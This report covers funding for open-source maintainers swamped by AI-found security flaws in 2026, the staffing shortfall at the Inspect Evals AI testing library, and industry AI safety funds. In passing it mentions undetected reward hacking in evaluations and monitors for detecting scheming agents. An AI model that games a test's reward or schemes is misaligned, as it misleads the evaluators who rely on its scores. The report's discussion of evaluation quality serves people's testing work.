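The next large sum, $12.5 million that seven technology companies gave to Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF in March 2026, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), arrived during a different emergency. For the three earlier ones, the record is much better on promises than on payments. Blank cells mark missing evidence, not an absence of money:

| Incident | Money promised | Money delivered | Duration | Change in the affected project |
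|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | About $6 million to the CII for all its projects | Salaries for two OpenSSL developers, plus grants to other projects | About three years | OpenSSL's commits more than tripled and its code became simpler |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Over $30 million towards a $150 million plan | Less than promised, according to Black | Companies began moving staff to AI about a year later | Log4j's security was adequate after two years, according to Groh |
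| xz backdoor, 2024 |  |  |  | Collin regained control and removed the backdoor |

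## The 2026 surge in AI-found flaws and the money that followed

In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty, which had paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. People were using AI tools to write plausible but wrong reports, more than curl's developers could read. Within a few months AI models had begun to find large numbers of real flaws, which were a harder problem for maintainers.

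*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Christopher Robinson, the OpenSSF's chief technology officer, dates the change to that spring. Anthropic had just given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting flaws, and OpenAI followed with similar programmes. According to Robinson, even Stenberg now sees the value of AI for finding vulnerabilities.

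OpenSSL's developers told Infosecurity, which published Poireault's article, that their security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to about 70. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) gives Robinson's estimate that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. By March some projects were getting hundreds at once, often from people who couldn't answer questions about their reports.

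The number of published flaws has also risen. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites a count of 88,601 new entries in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws, by 29 October 2026. That was more than double the number by the same date in 2025. GNOME, a free desktop for Linux computers, had 13 entries in 2023 and 141 in the first nine months of 2026. GNOME names AI as the primary cause, though its maintainers had also become better at recording flaws.

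Many of the reports describe the same flaws. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private security list for its core code "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same results. Finding a flaw is a best-shot task in Varian's terms, so duplicate reports only add to the number of messages to read.

### What companies and the US government offered

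The first large response came in March, when Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to help maintainers sort through reports and repair the flaws. Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF manage the money. The sum was about twice what the CII's members had pledged over three years, and more than half of Alpha-Omega's total previous grants, which the Linux Foundation put at over $20 million.

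In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let large technology companies and the Linux Foundation use Mythos Preview to look for flaws. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running its models, and $4 million in cash. $2.5 million of the cash went to Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF. Anthropic had also contributed to the March grants, so adding the totals from the two announcements may count some money twice.

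The other $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. Apache used it, with $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, to start an initiative that will run for at least three years and has a goal of $10 million. Anthropic's gift equaled about 63% of the $2.4 million Apache brought in during 2024. The Linux Foundation brought in $292 million that year, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. It's FOSS welcomed the money in *Anthropic Just Handed Apache $1.5M to Secure the Open Source Stack* but complained that big donations tend to go to established foundations while smaller projects struggle.

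In May, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced a far larger sum, $5 billion, for Project Lightwell. The project, with more than 20,000 engineers, is meant to find flaws in open-source software and test repairs for business customers. Red Hat sells the service by subscription. In the announcement, the companies didn't give a period for the spending or separate new money from existing salaries. The total is about $250,000 per engineer, which might cover a year or two of their time. Project Lightwell is an investment in a product, so comparing it directly with the March grants would be misleading.

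The Linux Foundation announced Akrites in June, with 19 founding members that include AI companies, banks and security firms. Akrites is meant to give maintainers one place to receive reports of flaws and get help fixing them, so that they don't hear separately from every company that scans their code. Members pay fees based on their tier, and each must contribute between one and ten engineers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. The founders alone would therefore supply between 19 and 190 engineers. Alpha-Omega is providing seed money.

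The White House followed in July with Gold Eagle, a plan for a national clearinghouse that would receive reports of flaws and coordinate repairs. It covers open-source software and the companies that run critical infrastructure. The White House said the programme would use the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it came with no new budget. CISA, one of the agencies involved, had already lost most of its open-source specialists.

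This table sets out what each response had produced, with a blank where evidence is missing:

| Response | Payer and amount | Terms | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| March grants | Seven AI and cloud companies, $12.5 million | Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF manage the money for maintainers' benefit | Alpha-Omega was funding 26 security engineers, perhaps partly from this money |
| Project Glasswing, April | Anthropic, up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash | Partners use the model; cash goes to open-source foundations | Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models and knew of 629 repairs by 2 November |
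| Lightwell, May | IBM and Red Hat, $5 billion | Customers subscribe; projects receive the fixes | Eleven banks and payment companies were early adopters at launch |
| Akrites, June | Members' fees and engineers, plus seed money | Fixes go back to each project | Draft tools and thousands of reports after two months, about 30% of them duplicates |
| Gold Eagle, July | US government, existing resources | Clearinghouse for reports and repairs |  |

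Robinson, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, expected its platform to start taking automated reports in September. Chainguard, a security company, and groups led by Nvidia and the financial industry launched three more initiatives over the summer. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Infosecurity that some banks had used AI to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix.

### Free repairs and paid repairs

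Once a project publishes a fix, everyone can use it, so the fix is a public good no matter who paid for it. Lightwell gives its fixes to the projects and sells customers tested repairs for the versions they already run. Those repairs are a club good, much like OpenSSL's paid fixes for old releases, and they do just as little for users who can neither pay nor upgrade.

After someone shares a fix with a project, a maintainer still has to read the proposed code and check that it doesn't break anything for other users. If Lightwell's engineers help with this review, subscribers will be paying for work that benefits everyone, but if the engineers only send patches, they will add to the maintainers' backlog.

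Akrites is closer to a public good. Its fixes are supposed to go back into the original projects, and the finished platform will be open-source. The clearest example is its promise to act as "maintainer of last resort" when a critical package has no active maintainer. It is hard to sell support for an abandoned package to all of its users, since many won't know they have it, so a shared fund is a sensible way to pay for repairs.

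However, the promise covers only the latest version of a package. A company that needs the same repair in an older version may still have to buy it from a business like Lightwell. IBM and Red Hat belong to both efforts. Akrites is also like a club in some ways, because higher membership tiers bring greater benefits and the people working on a confidential flaw know about it before everyone else. That secrecy protects users while developers prepare a fix, but it also gives companies a reason to join.

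### The dispute over Akrites

Some developers thought Akrites was offering the wrong kind of help. The argument came up on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, in a discussion of GNOME's new rules for vulnerability reports. In a message quoted by Perez (2026), Eli Schwartz wrote on 31 July that the Linux Foundation was going to take over projects that didn't fix their software "fast enough". Schwartz had also heard that members could pay their dues in AI credits. Schwartz thought maintainers needed financial support, which they had lacked for 20 years.

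David Wheeler, who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that this misdescribed the plan. Wheeler (2026) quoted the launch announcement, which limits the last-resort role to packages with no active maintainer and says that other fixes will go back "on maintainers' terms". This answers the claim about takeovers, which Schwartz had presented as hearsay, but not the complaint about pay.

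Pipping (2026) pointed out that everything now depended on the meaning of "active" and asked how many weeks without a fix would make a maintainer inactive. The founders' documents are inconsistent on this point. The Linux Foundation's (2026) announcement refers to packages with "no active maintainer", whereas Akrites' open letter of the same day, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, refers to packages that have "no one maintaining" them. A package whose volunteer maintainer answers email once a month would fit the first description but perhaps not the second. Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) said only that an Alpha-Omega article on spotting neglected packages would "perhaps" explain the method.

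How Akrites defines an inactive project affects security as well as courtesy to maintainers. Before the xz backdoor, accounts complaining about slow maintenance helped push Lasse Collin into sharing control with an attacker. Anyone who can get a project declared inactive could apply the same pressure, so Akrites needs a rule that outsiders can't easily exploit.

Another objection, from Shepherd (2026), was that a licence may let anyone publish a changed version of a program without letting them use the project's name. Akrites could publish under a new name in such cases, but users would then have to notice the new version and switch to it, and the same requirement limited LibreSSL's reach. Veli (2026) worried about duplication, since Linux distributions already coordinate repairs through a private list.

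Akrites does have support from people who represent maintainers. Rebecca Rumbul, who runs the Rust Foundation, a founding member of Akrites, said companies had taken maintainers' goodwill for granted for too long. She expects Akrites to bring money and full-time help. In the open letter, the signatories similarly admit that "collectively, we need to contribute more".

### Why labour is the constraint

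Repairs have fallen far behind reports, by Anthropic's own figures. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 that had been repaired. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 that had been repaired (Anthropic, 2026). The share repaired had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number awaiting repair had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

These figures may somewhat overstate the problem. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic notes that researchers customarily give developers 90 days before publishing a flaw. Maintainers may also have made repairs without telling the company. But over those five months Anthropic reported between six and seven flaws for each additional repair it learned of, and other organisations were sending reports too. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design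 patches.

Reports also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that five months into Glasswing, only 9.8% of Anthropic's 26,153 findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic works with outside firms to check what its models find, which protects maintainers from false alarms but takes people and time. In June, when hardly any of the flaws had been patched, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that something about the data seemed "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. The later figures don't show whether the unchecked findings are as good as the checked ones.

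The time each report takes is easier to estimate. A maintainer of ImageMagick, a program for editing pictures, said it took 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand one. At that rate, OpenSSL's nine messages a month would have taken between four and a half and nine hours, and 70 would take between 35 and 70. The real figures are probably lower because some messages are simple enquiries, but they don't include any time for repairs. OpenSSL at least has paid staff. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) says AI has made contributions less work to create but not less work to review.

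AI can also write fixes. Google says its CodeMender system contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, as Zorz reports. People still have to decide whether to accept such fixes, and a mistaken change to an encryption library can do as much damage as the flaw it was meant to fix.

Alpha-Omega has responded by funding more security help. Since May it has paid for engineers who work inside open-source organisations, where they check reports, help write fixes and handle emergencies. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* counts 26 of these "Security Engineers in Residence" in 11 communities, including those behind Rust, PHP, FreeBSD and Linux. The fund projects that they will check, sort or repair about 7,300 findings in six months. That would be about 11 a week for each engineer, but Alpha-Omega extrapolated the total from two-week surveys, and it doesn't separate repaired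 flaws from those an engineer has only looked at.

The results at Drupal, a free system for running websites, are more concrete. From June to October 2026, its volunteer security team and the engineers funded by Alpha-Omega issued 256 advisories, more than the team had issued in the previous two and a half years. As with OpenSSL after Heartbleed, the increase probably reflects harder searching rather than worse code. The extra engineers let the team deal with the flaws that were found.

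The funding for those jobs is short-term, though. The engineers started on six-month terms, which Alpha-Omega has renewed for another six months, whereas the CII paid OpenSSL's developers for three years. The organisation for the Erlang and Elixir programming languages, where monthly published flaws rose from one in January to 80 in August, has already said its work needs sustained funding. In November, after a series of flaws in PHP, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) also asked policymakers for sustained funding.

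A pilot by GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tested another way to save maintainers' time. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) gives the steps:

1. A Microsoft AI model scanned the code.
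2. GitHub's security team removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers confirmed by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out a repair.
4. The researchers sent the maintainers a private report with the suggested repair.

The manual checks took about two days per project. By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached users in an official release. That is a far better rate than Anthropic's 12%, but the comparison is rough. The six projects were well known and had all received support from a GitHub fund, so their maintainers may have had more time than most. The pilot also had no comparison group that got ordinary reports. Still, the pilot suggests that a small team of skilled people can save maintainers a lot of work, at least while the number of projects is small.

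Kroah-Hartman had made a related point in March, in the announcement of the $12.5 million. "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem," he said of the strain that AI tools were putting on security teams. He praised the OpenSSF, whose staff could help maintainers sort and process reports. Steve Marquess had described a similar shortage of help at OpenSSL in 2014.

Some volunteers have stopped work for a while. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October, after curl took a similar break. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that no emergency occurred and that the foundation will probably schedule another break. September was still its busiest month so far for published flaws, even though the pause began midway through the month. GNOME faces a more lasting gap because Michael Catanzaro,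 who has tracked its security reports largely alone since 2020, leaves the role in December, according to Rudra (2026), in *GNOME's Security Might Be in Peril as Lone Tracker Goes Off*.

### Rewriting the code with AI

In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed removing many of these flaws by using AI to translate important open-source code from C and C++ into Rust, a memory-safe language. Rust automatically prevents most of the mistakes that let a program read or write outside its allotted memory, so a Rust version of OpenSSL's heartbeat code would very probably have stopped with an error instead of leaking passwords. Under the plan, called the Great Refactor, the US government would put about $100 million into a new research organisation, which would aim to secure 100 million lines of code by 2030.

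Public money makes sense for this, because every user would benefit and no single company would gain enough to pay for it all. But the budget comes to $1 a line, which is plausible only if AI does nearly all the translation and most of the checking. Checking may be harder than translating, because the new program has to behave like the old one even in situations the tests don't cover.

Users would also have to adopt the new versions, and many of the packages that Amazon helped rewrite after Log4Shell gained few users. Maintainers who know C may not want to maintain a large amount of machine-written Rust. A memory-safe language would not have stopped Log4Shell or the xz backdoor, because neither was a memory error. The proposal looks strongest for old, stable libraries that handle untrusted data and have good tests. For those, a one-time payment might reduce future reports, while hiring more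 people would only help answer them.

### What changed between 2014 and 2026

Heartbleed was one flaw in one library, so companies could see where to send money. In 2026, a new AI capability exposed flaws in thousands of projects at about the same time. No single repair will end the emergency, and a fund that chose a few famous projects, as the CII did, would miss most of the affected ones.

Some of the funders also helped create the burden. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft build or sell models that find flaws, and they are paying a small part of what others spend dealing with the results. The companies that paid in 2014 had neglected OpenSSL, but they hadn't made its developers' work harder. Schwartz blamed AI companies and other Linux Foundation members for putting users at risk.

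There was a good case for searching early, because the flaws already existed and attackers would eventually have had models capable of finding them. The companies behind Akrites argue that defenders have a limited time to get ahead. But finding flaws only helps users if someone fixes them and people install the fixes. Until then, each new person who knows about a flaw adds to the risk that it will leak, as the Akrites letter acknowledges.

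The form of the help therefore matters as much as the amount. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits as in cash. Recipients can use credits to remove duplicate reports and draft repairs, but they can just as easily use them to search for more flaws, and credits can't pay a maintainer's rent. An AI company can also reduce the burden without giving money, by checking its findings properly, attaching a tested repair and sending reports no faster than a project can handle them.

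## Inspect Evals: a widely used AI testing library short of maintainers

The software that governments use to test AI models also depends on a few maintainers. In autumn 2025 the team behind Inspect Evals, a free library of AI tests, needed $50,000 to get through the next three months. The team already had a government contract, and the library's users included some of the best-known organisations in AI testing.

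Inspect Evals is a collection of AI tests built with Inspect, and people often confuse the two. Inspect is an evaluation framework that supplies the parts most tests need, such as code for putting questions to a model, running its commands safely and recording the results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, released Inspect in May 2024. Inspect Evals began as a few examples, and UK AISI officially launched it that November with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Separate teams run the two projects. Jay, head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, called the structure "pretty confusing" in a forum comment.

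Sharing a framework saves each organisation from building its own. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. However, Apollo wrote in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that moving its existing tests might take weeks and that outside maintainers might not prioritise the features it needed. METR, another organisation that tests advanced models, built its own platform on Inspect and contributes code to it.

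### From a task to a score

A test in Inspect is called a task. It combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, as UK AISI explains in the framework's documentation. One of the tests in the library, GPQA, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* notes that people with PhD-level expertise in the relevant subject get 65% of them right. A simple version of the test would run like this:

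1. The dataset supplies a question, the possible answers and the letter of the correct one.
2. The solver sends the question to the model, with instructions on how to answer, and collects the reply.
3. The scorer finds the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the correct one.
4. After the last question, the scorer works out the percentage of correct answers.

A small mistake in step 3 could mislead people. Suppose the test has 200 questions and a model answers 150 correctly, or 75%. In 30 of those replies it puts the letter in bold type, which the scorer doesn't recognise and so marks wrong. The reported score is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The model did better than the experts but appears to have done worse. The mistake could be easy to miss, because nothing crashes and 60% is a believable result.

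If three institutes run the same code, they will all get about 60%, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If each wrote its own scorer, differences between their results would probably prompt someone to check. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, who all worked on Inspect Evals, warn in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) that a widely adopted library could spread errors across the research community in this way.

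Michael Schmatz of UK AISI said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) based its version of Cybench, a test made from hacking-competition challenges, on the copy in Inspect Evals. He cited this as evidence of the library's influence and didn't suggest that the code was faulty. But any mistake in that copy could have affected both the UK and US governments' results.

Some users have told Arcadia Impact about silent faults in the library's tests, including badly configured tools and undetected reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the intended work. Other faults come from outside software that the tests rely on. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, released version 4.0.0 of its software, some evaluations stopped working entirely. An update can also change how a test behaves without anyone realising.

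Some tests have faults before anyone adds them to a shared library. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined several tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In MedAgentBench, a clinical test, a tool reports that it has written to a record when it hasn't, and the grader accepts that report as evidence. The audit covered the original tests, not the copies in Inspect Evals, and it doesn't link any defect to a particular published score. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a similar problem in studies that change a question's wording to see whether the answer changes. A bug that keeps the change from reaching the model makes the model look more consistent than it is.

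### How the maintainers check a test

Most tests begin as code that researchers wrote for a paper. Volunteers rewrite many of them for Inspect Evals in groups that last five weeks, each with one manager and five to ten engineers. According to Abbas and colleagues, a volunteer first writes a plan for the manager and another volunteer to review. Volunteers then pair up to check each other's code on part of the data. Automated tests cover the basic functions, and someone reads the logs to make sure a leading model or a person could complete the questions.

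The maintainers also compare a leading model's score with the published result, allowing a 5% difference in either direction. Larger differences are fairly common because researchers often don't publish the exact settings they used. Running a whole test can be expensive, so contributors often use a random 10–20% of the questions or stop after spending $100.

A small sample makes this check much weaker. Suppose the published score on a 200-question test is 65%, and a contributor runs 40 questions. The new version passes if the model gets between 24 and 28 right. If $p$ is the model's true rate of correct answers on the new version, and each question is an independent draw, the chance of passing is

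$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=24}^{28}\binom{40}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{40-k}$$

A faulty version that lowers the true rate to 55% would pass about 30% of the time. A correct version, with a true rate of 65%, would fail about 41% of the time, and somebody would have to investigate a problem that didn't exist. With all 200 questions, these error rates would fall to about 9% and 12%, respectively. A better-funded library could therefore spend some of its money on more model runs.

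After a test is added to the library, maintainers have to repeat the manual checks whenever the code changes. A test that relies on a live online service can also become easier or harder without any change to its own code. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) proposes using AI agents to compare a test's instructions with earlier runs and users' complaints, then draft repairs. This would save time, but maintainers would still need to review the drafts.

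Volunteers can therefore add to the maintainers' workload. Each group of volunteers finishes after five weeks, but someone has to maintain its evaluations for as long as people use them. The library had more than 70 evaluations in July 2025 and more than 90 by September. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, paid for coordinating the volunteers, while UK AISI funded development and maintenance.

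### The autumn 2025 shortfall

UK AISI had been paying Arcadia Impact to manage the library since January 2025. In a request on Manifund, a website for funding projects, Arcadia Impact said it expected £53,000 from UK AISI for September to November 2025. It had asked to expand from 1.5 full-time posts to 3.0, but its capacity fell to 1.2. It attributed the fall to budget constraints and a new requirement to take 20% value-added tax out of the contract's total.

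The team had promised contributors a first response to proposed code within three days and follow-up replies within 24 hours, and it aimed to answer bug reports within three days. Judging by past data, it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet these targets more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. These are presumably weekly figures, since the request lists most staff by weekly hours. If so, the team had about half an hour a week for each evaluation, including time spent reviewing new ones.

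Arcadia listed six people, and only one, Jay Bailey, was due to work full-time. Bailey, a former UK AISI engineer, planned to start in mid-October. The main senior engineer, Matt Fisher, worked 20 to 30 hours a week. One of the others had a job at a bank, another was finishing a degree, and a third also had contract work with Anthropic.

The shortage of maintainers made extra work for the library's users. Six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI sent detailed feedback that September. Users didn't fully trust some of the tests, so they ran their own checks, and different organisations repeated the same work. As in the ten-firm example, each organisation had a reason to let someone else pay for a proper check. UK AISI was the only user listed in the request as paying for the library.

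Arcadia asked for $50,000 in bridge funding. This would raise its budget for the three months to £90,000 and cover about three full-time posts. At that rate, the team would cost about £360,000 a year. Without the money, Arcadia expected either to stop most code reviews and bug fixes or to cut management heavily.

It got the full amount from Manifund's regrantors, individuals who award grants from donor-funded budgets. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 but thought the library deserved hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars from a large funder. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over in the long term. Nanda said evaluations weren't his field and cited the users' endorsements.

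Arcadia wrote the request to raise money, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. It also chose whom to ask for testimonials. Some of the testimonials describe prompt service. One contributor said the maintainers usually reviewed code within 24 hours, and another said they had reviewed five of six submissions within three business days. Arcadia also reported complaints about slow responses, but most of the request concerns what would happen after the cut. The evidence for an imminent shortage is stronger than the evidence that the library was already failing.

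### From a library to a register

On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file with the details, which Inspect Evals adds to a public register. The existing tests stay in the library, which had grown to more than 120 evaluations containing over 200 tasks.

Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that keeping so many tests in one package had become unsustainable. Results are easier to reproduce if a test always uses the same versions of other software, but different tests may need conflicting versions. Users also wanted reliable tests, and the checks this required made submitting a test slow and difficult. The document doesn't mention money. The old process would have been hard for a team of 1.2 to keep up, and probably for a team of three as well.

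The new checks are much lighter. Each entry in the register points to a specific version of the code, so later changes don't affect users until someone updates the entry. According to Inspect Evals, automated checks confirm that this version is publicly available and doesn't duplicate another test. Anthropic's Claude then checks whether the test has a dataset and a scorer, whether its description is accurate and whether the code does anything malicious, such as stealing passwords. None of the listed checks compares the test's scores with published results. The library's guidelines on validity and scoring are no longer mandatory, although the maintainers plan to show users how well each test follows them.

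This is a reasonable choice for a small team, and it keeps one test's software from breaking another's. But it moves much of the checking to authors and users. Authors may lose interest after publishing a paper, and the institutes that complained about running their own checks may have to run more of them. A correction also won't reach people who use the registered version until someone updates its entry.

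The sources are less clear about who has been paying for the library since the bridge grant. Jay wrote in an undated comment that Arcadia ran the project under contract to UK AISI and was restructuring. The register's documents name another organisation, Generality Labs, as the maintainer of a template for new tests. In June 2026 UK AISI said Inspect Evals had more than 200 ready-made evaluations, a figure that probably counts individual tasks. None of these accounts gives the current budget, number of staff or backlog, or mentions a grant on the scale Hobbhahn suggested.

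### How other shared tools get money

Inspect itself seems to be in a stronger position. More than 240 people have contributed to it, and its creator, JJ Allaire, later founded Meridian Labs, a non-profit that now hosts the framework. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records a new version on 31 October. One fix was for a bug that stopped a whole test item when a single agent reached its limit. Such a bug can lower a score without anyone noticing.

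Meridian Labs has taken on other tools. In May 2026, Anthropic gave it control of Petri, which tests how models behave. IT Brief reported that the move was meant to keep Petri independent of any one AI company, so that others would see its findings as neutral. In October, Meridian supported the release of UK AISI's *Transect* (2026), which helps people follow what an agent did during a long test.

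Even so, some of the work on Inspect has depended on very short grants. After contributing to it full-time for one month, a developer asked for another $10,000 on Manifund to cover the next month while looking for long-term funding. Meridian had already based parts of two of its packages on this developer's code.

Two tools for studying the inside of AI models also began with small grants. Neuronpedia is a website for exploring patterns in a model's internal activity. SAE Lens is a library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders, which split that activity into simpler parts. In July 2023 two Manifund regrantors, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, gave Neuronpedia $2,500, its first outside funding, and Joseph Bloom $25,000 for six months of research. Bloom used the grant to release SAE Lens and to work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a related project.

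This table compares the four tools, with blanks where evidence is missing:

| Tool | Known users | Paid staff | Funding and its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals | UK AISI, CAISI, METR, RAND | 1.2 posts in autumn 2025, about 3.0 with the bridge grant | £53,000 from UK AISI and $50,000 from regrantors for three months |
| Inspect | UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research |  | Backing from UK AISI since 2024; one contributor funded month by month |
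| Neuronpedia | Google DeepMind, Anthropic |  | $2,500 in 2023, then donations from four other funders |
| SAE Lens | Interpretability researchers | One researcher at first | $25,000 for six months |

Manifund presented the grants to Neuronpedia and Bloom among its greatest successes while raising money for more regranting, so the remarkable value they seem to offer isn't typical. They also show that a small grant can start a useful tool, but not that it can maintain one for years. Bloom now leads UK AISI's work on model transparency, which is good for AI safety. But when a library's maintainer takes another full-time job, the library loses much of its upkeep unless the new employer pays for it or someone else takes over.

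Developers of other projects are still asking for grants that don't cover wages. In 2026 Netan Mangal, an engineer with a full-time job, asked for $13,400 on Manifund to build a shared set of safety tests for models that anyone can download. Most of the money was for computing, and none was for a salary. Mangal had received $2,000 from another funder in July. If many organisations come to rely on these tests, they will depend on what Mangal can do outside a full-time job.

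### Inspect Evals in 2025 and OpenSSL in 2013

OpenSSL's figures here are the ones that became public after Heartbleed, in 2014:

|  | OpenSSL, 2013 | Inspect Evals, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A large share of encrypted websites, plus phones and other products | Government institutes, METR, RAND and other researchers |
| Staff | About one full-time developer, helped by people with day jobs | 1.2 full-time posts before the bridge grant |
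| Main income | Consulting and support contracts | One government contract |
| Donations | About $2,000 a year | $50,000 for one quarter |
| Unfinished work | Almost 1,500 issues | About two-thirds of the minimum engineering hours |
| Likely harm from a hidden fault | Stolen passwords and keys | Wrong scores |

Inspect Evals and OpenSSL had very similar staffing, but Inspect Evals had a better customer. Unlike most of OpenSSL's customers, UK AISI had helped create the library and paid specifically for its upkeep. But relying on one institute meant that its budget and a change in how it handled tax could cut the team's capacity by a fifth, whereas OpenSSL's income, though small, came from more than one customer.

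Inspect Evals also has far fewer users. This makes it easier to find out what they need, and eight people at two institutes could describe most of the library's problems. A few large users would also find it easier to agree on how to share the cost, since they already know one another. But there are fewer organisations to ask for money, and many are public bodies or non-profits with tight budgets.

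The biggest difference is that Heartbleed let attackers steal from the public directly, while a faulty evaluation does no harm until someone relies on its score, for example by releasing a model that is more dangerous than it appeared. Institutes usually run many tests and can read the logs, so they are unlikely to misjudge a model because of one wrong score alone. A website can't undo the theft of a password, but an institute that has kept the model's replies can score them again, though only after someone notices the error and fixes the code.

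## Pooled funds for AI safety that did not wait for a disaster

In October 2023, two years before Inspect Evals ran short of money, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, their joint industry body. Its purpose was to support better tests of AI models. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also contributed. The first commitments came to over $10 million, compared with about $6 million for the CII.

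No accident or attack prompted the fund. Earlier in 2023 the companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report flaws in their AI systems. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Forum described the fund as an important part of fulfilling that commitment. Political attention seems to have helped prompt the fund, as Heartbleed prompted the CII.

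### What the AI Safety Fund has paid for

The fund spent its money slowly. Its first grants, in April 2024, went to researchers it had invited to apply, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Twelve recipients shared $4 million. A second call for proposals closed in January 2025, but the 11 winners, who shared more than $5.2 million, did not get their awards until November. By comparison, the CII named its first projects in about a month, while Heartbleed was still in the news.

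A change of administrator may explain part of the delay. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund independently of the companies until June 2025, when it announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund.

The second round attracted over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the winners' project titles but not the size of each grant. Judging by the titles, four projects should produce benchmarks or evaluations that others could run. Three more involve software that others might reuse, including Apollo Research's monitors for detecting scheming by AI agents. The other four look more like studies, such as Morgan State University's comparison of people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI. If the grants were equal, the seven projects with reusable results would account for about $3.3 million. None of the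 titles mentions maintaining an existing tool.

The fund has helped produce some shared tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but as of December 2025 it had not released them because reviewers were still considering whether publication would be dangerous. A fixed set of questions needs less upkeep than a software library, but somebody still has to correct wrong answers, control access and write harder questions once models can answer most of the old ones.

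The fund has little money left. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the fund's total as $12 million, so the two rounds left at most about $2.8 million. The remainder may be smaller, since the Forum also says it has allocated more than $10 million. It plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects", which seems unlikely to cover a maintainer's salary.

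There is no public sign that the backers have replenished the fund. Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, but neither appears on the fund's list of supporters. The Forum's news list has no item about the fund after December 2025. The Forum's operating revenue was only $3 million in its 2025 financial year, so it could not easily refill the fund without new contributions. The companies acted before a disaster, but so far their support is closer to a single large donation than a lasting commitment.

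### ROOST and online safety

The non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) puts more emphasis on maintaining software. It launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 with $28 million. Its founding partners include Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and several philanthropies.

One reason Discord joined was that it had lost access to Smyte, an outside safety service, and concluded that an open system would be better, as François explains in *Launching ROOST*. If developers abandon an open-source tool, its users can keep their copies and pay someone else to maintain them.

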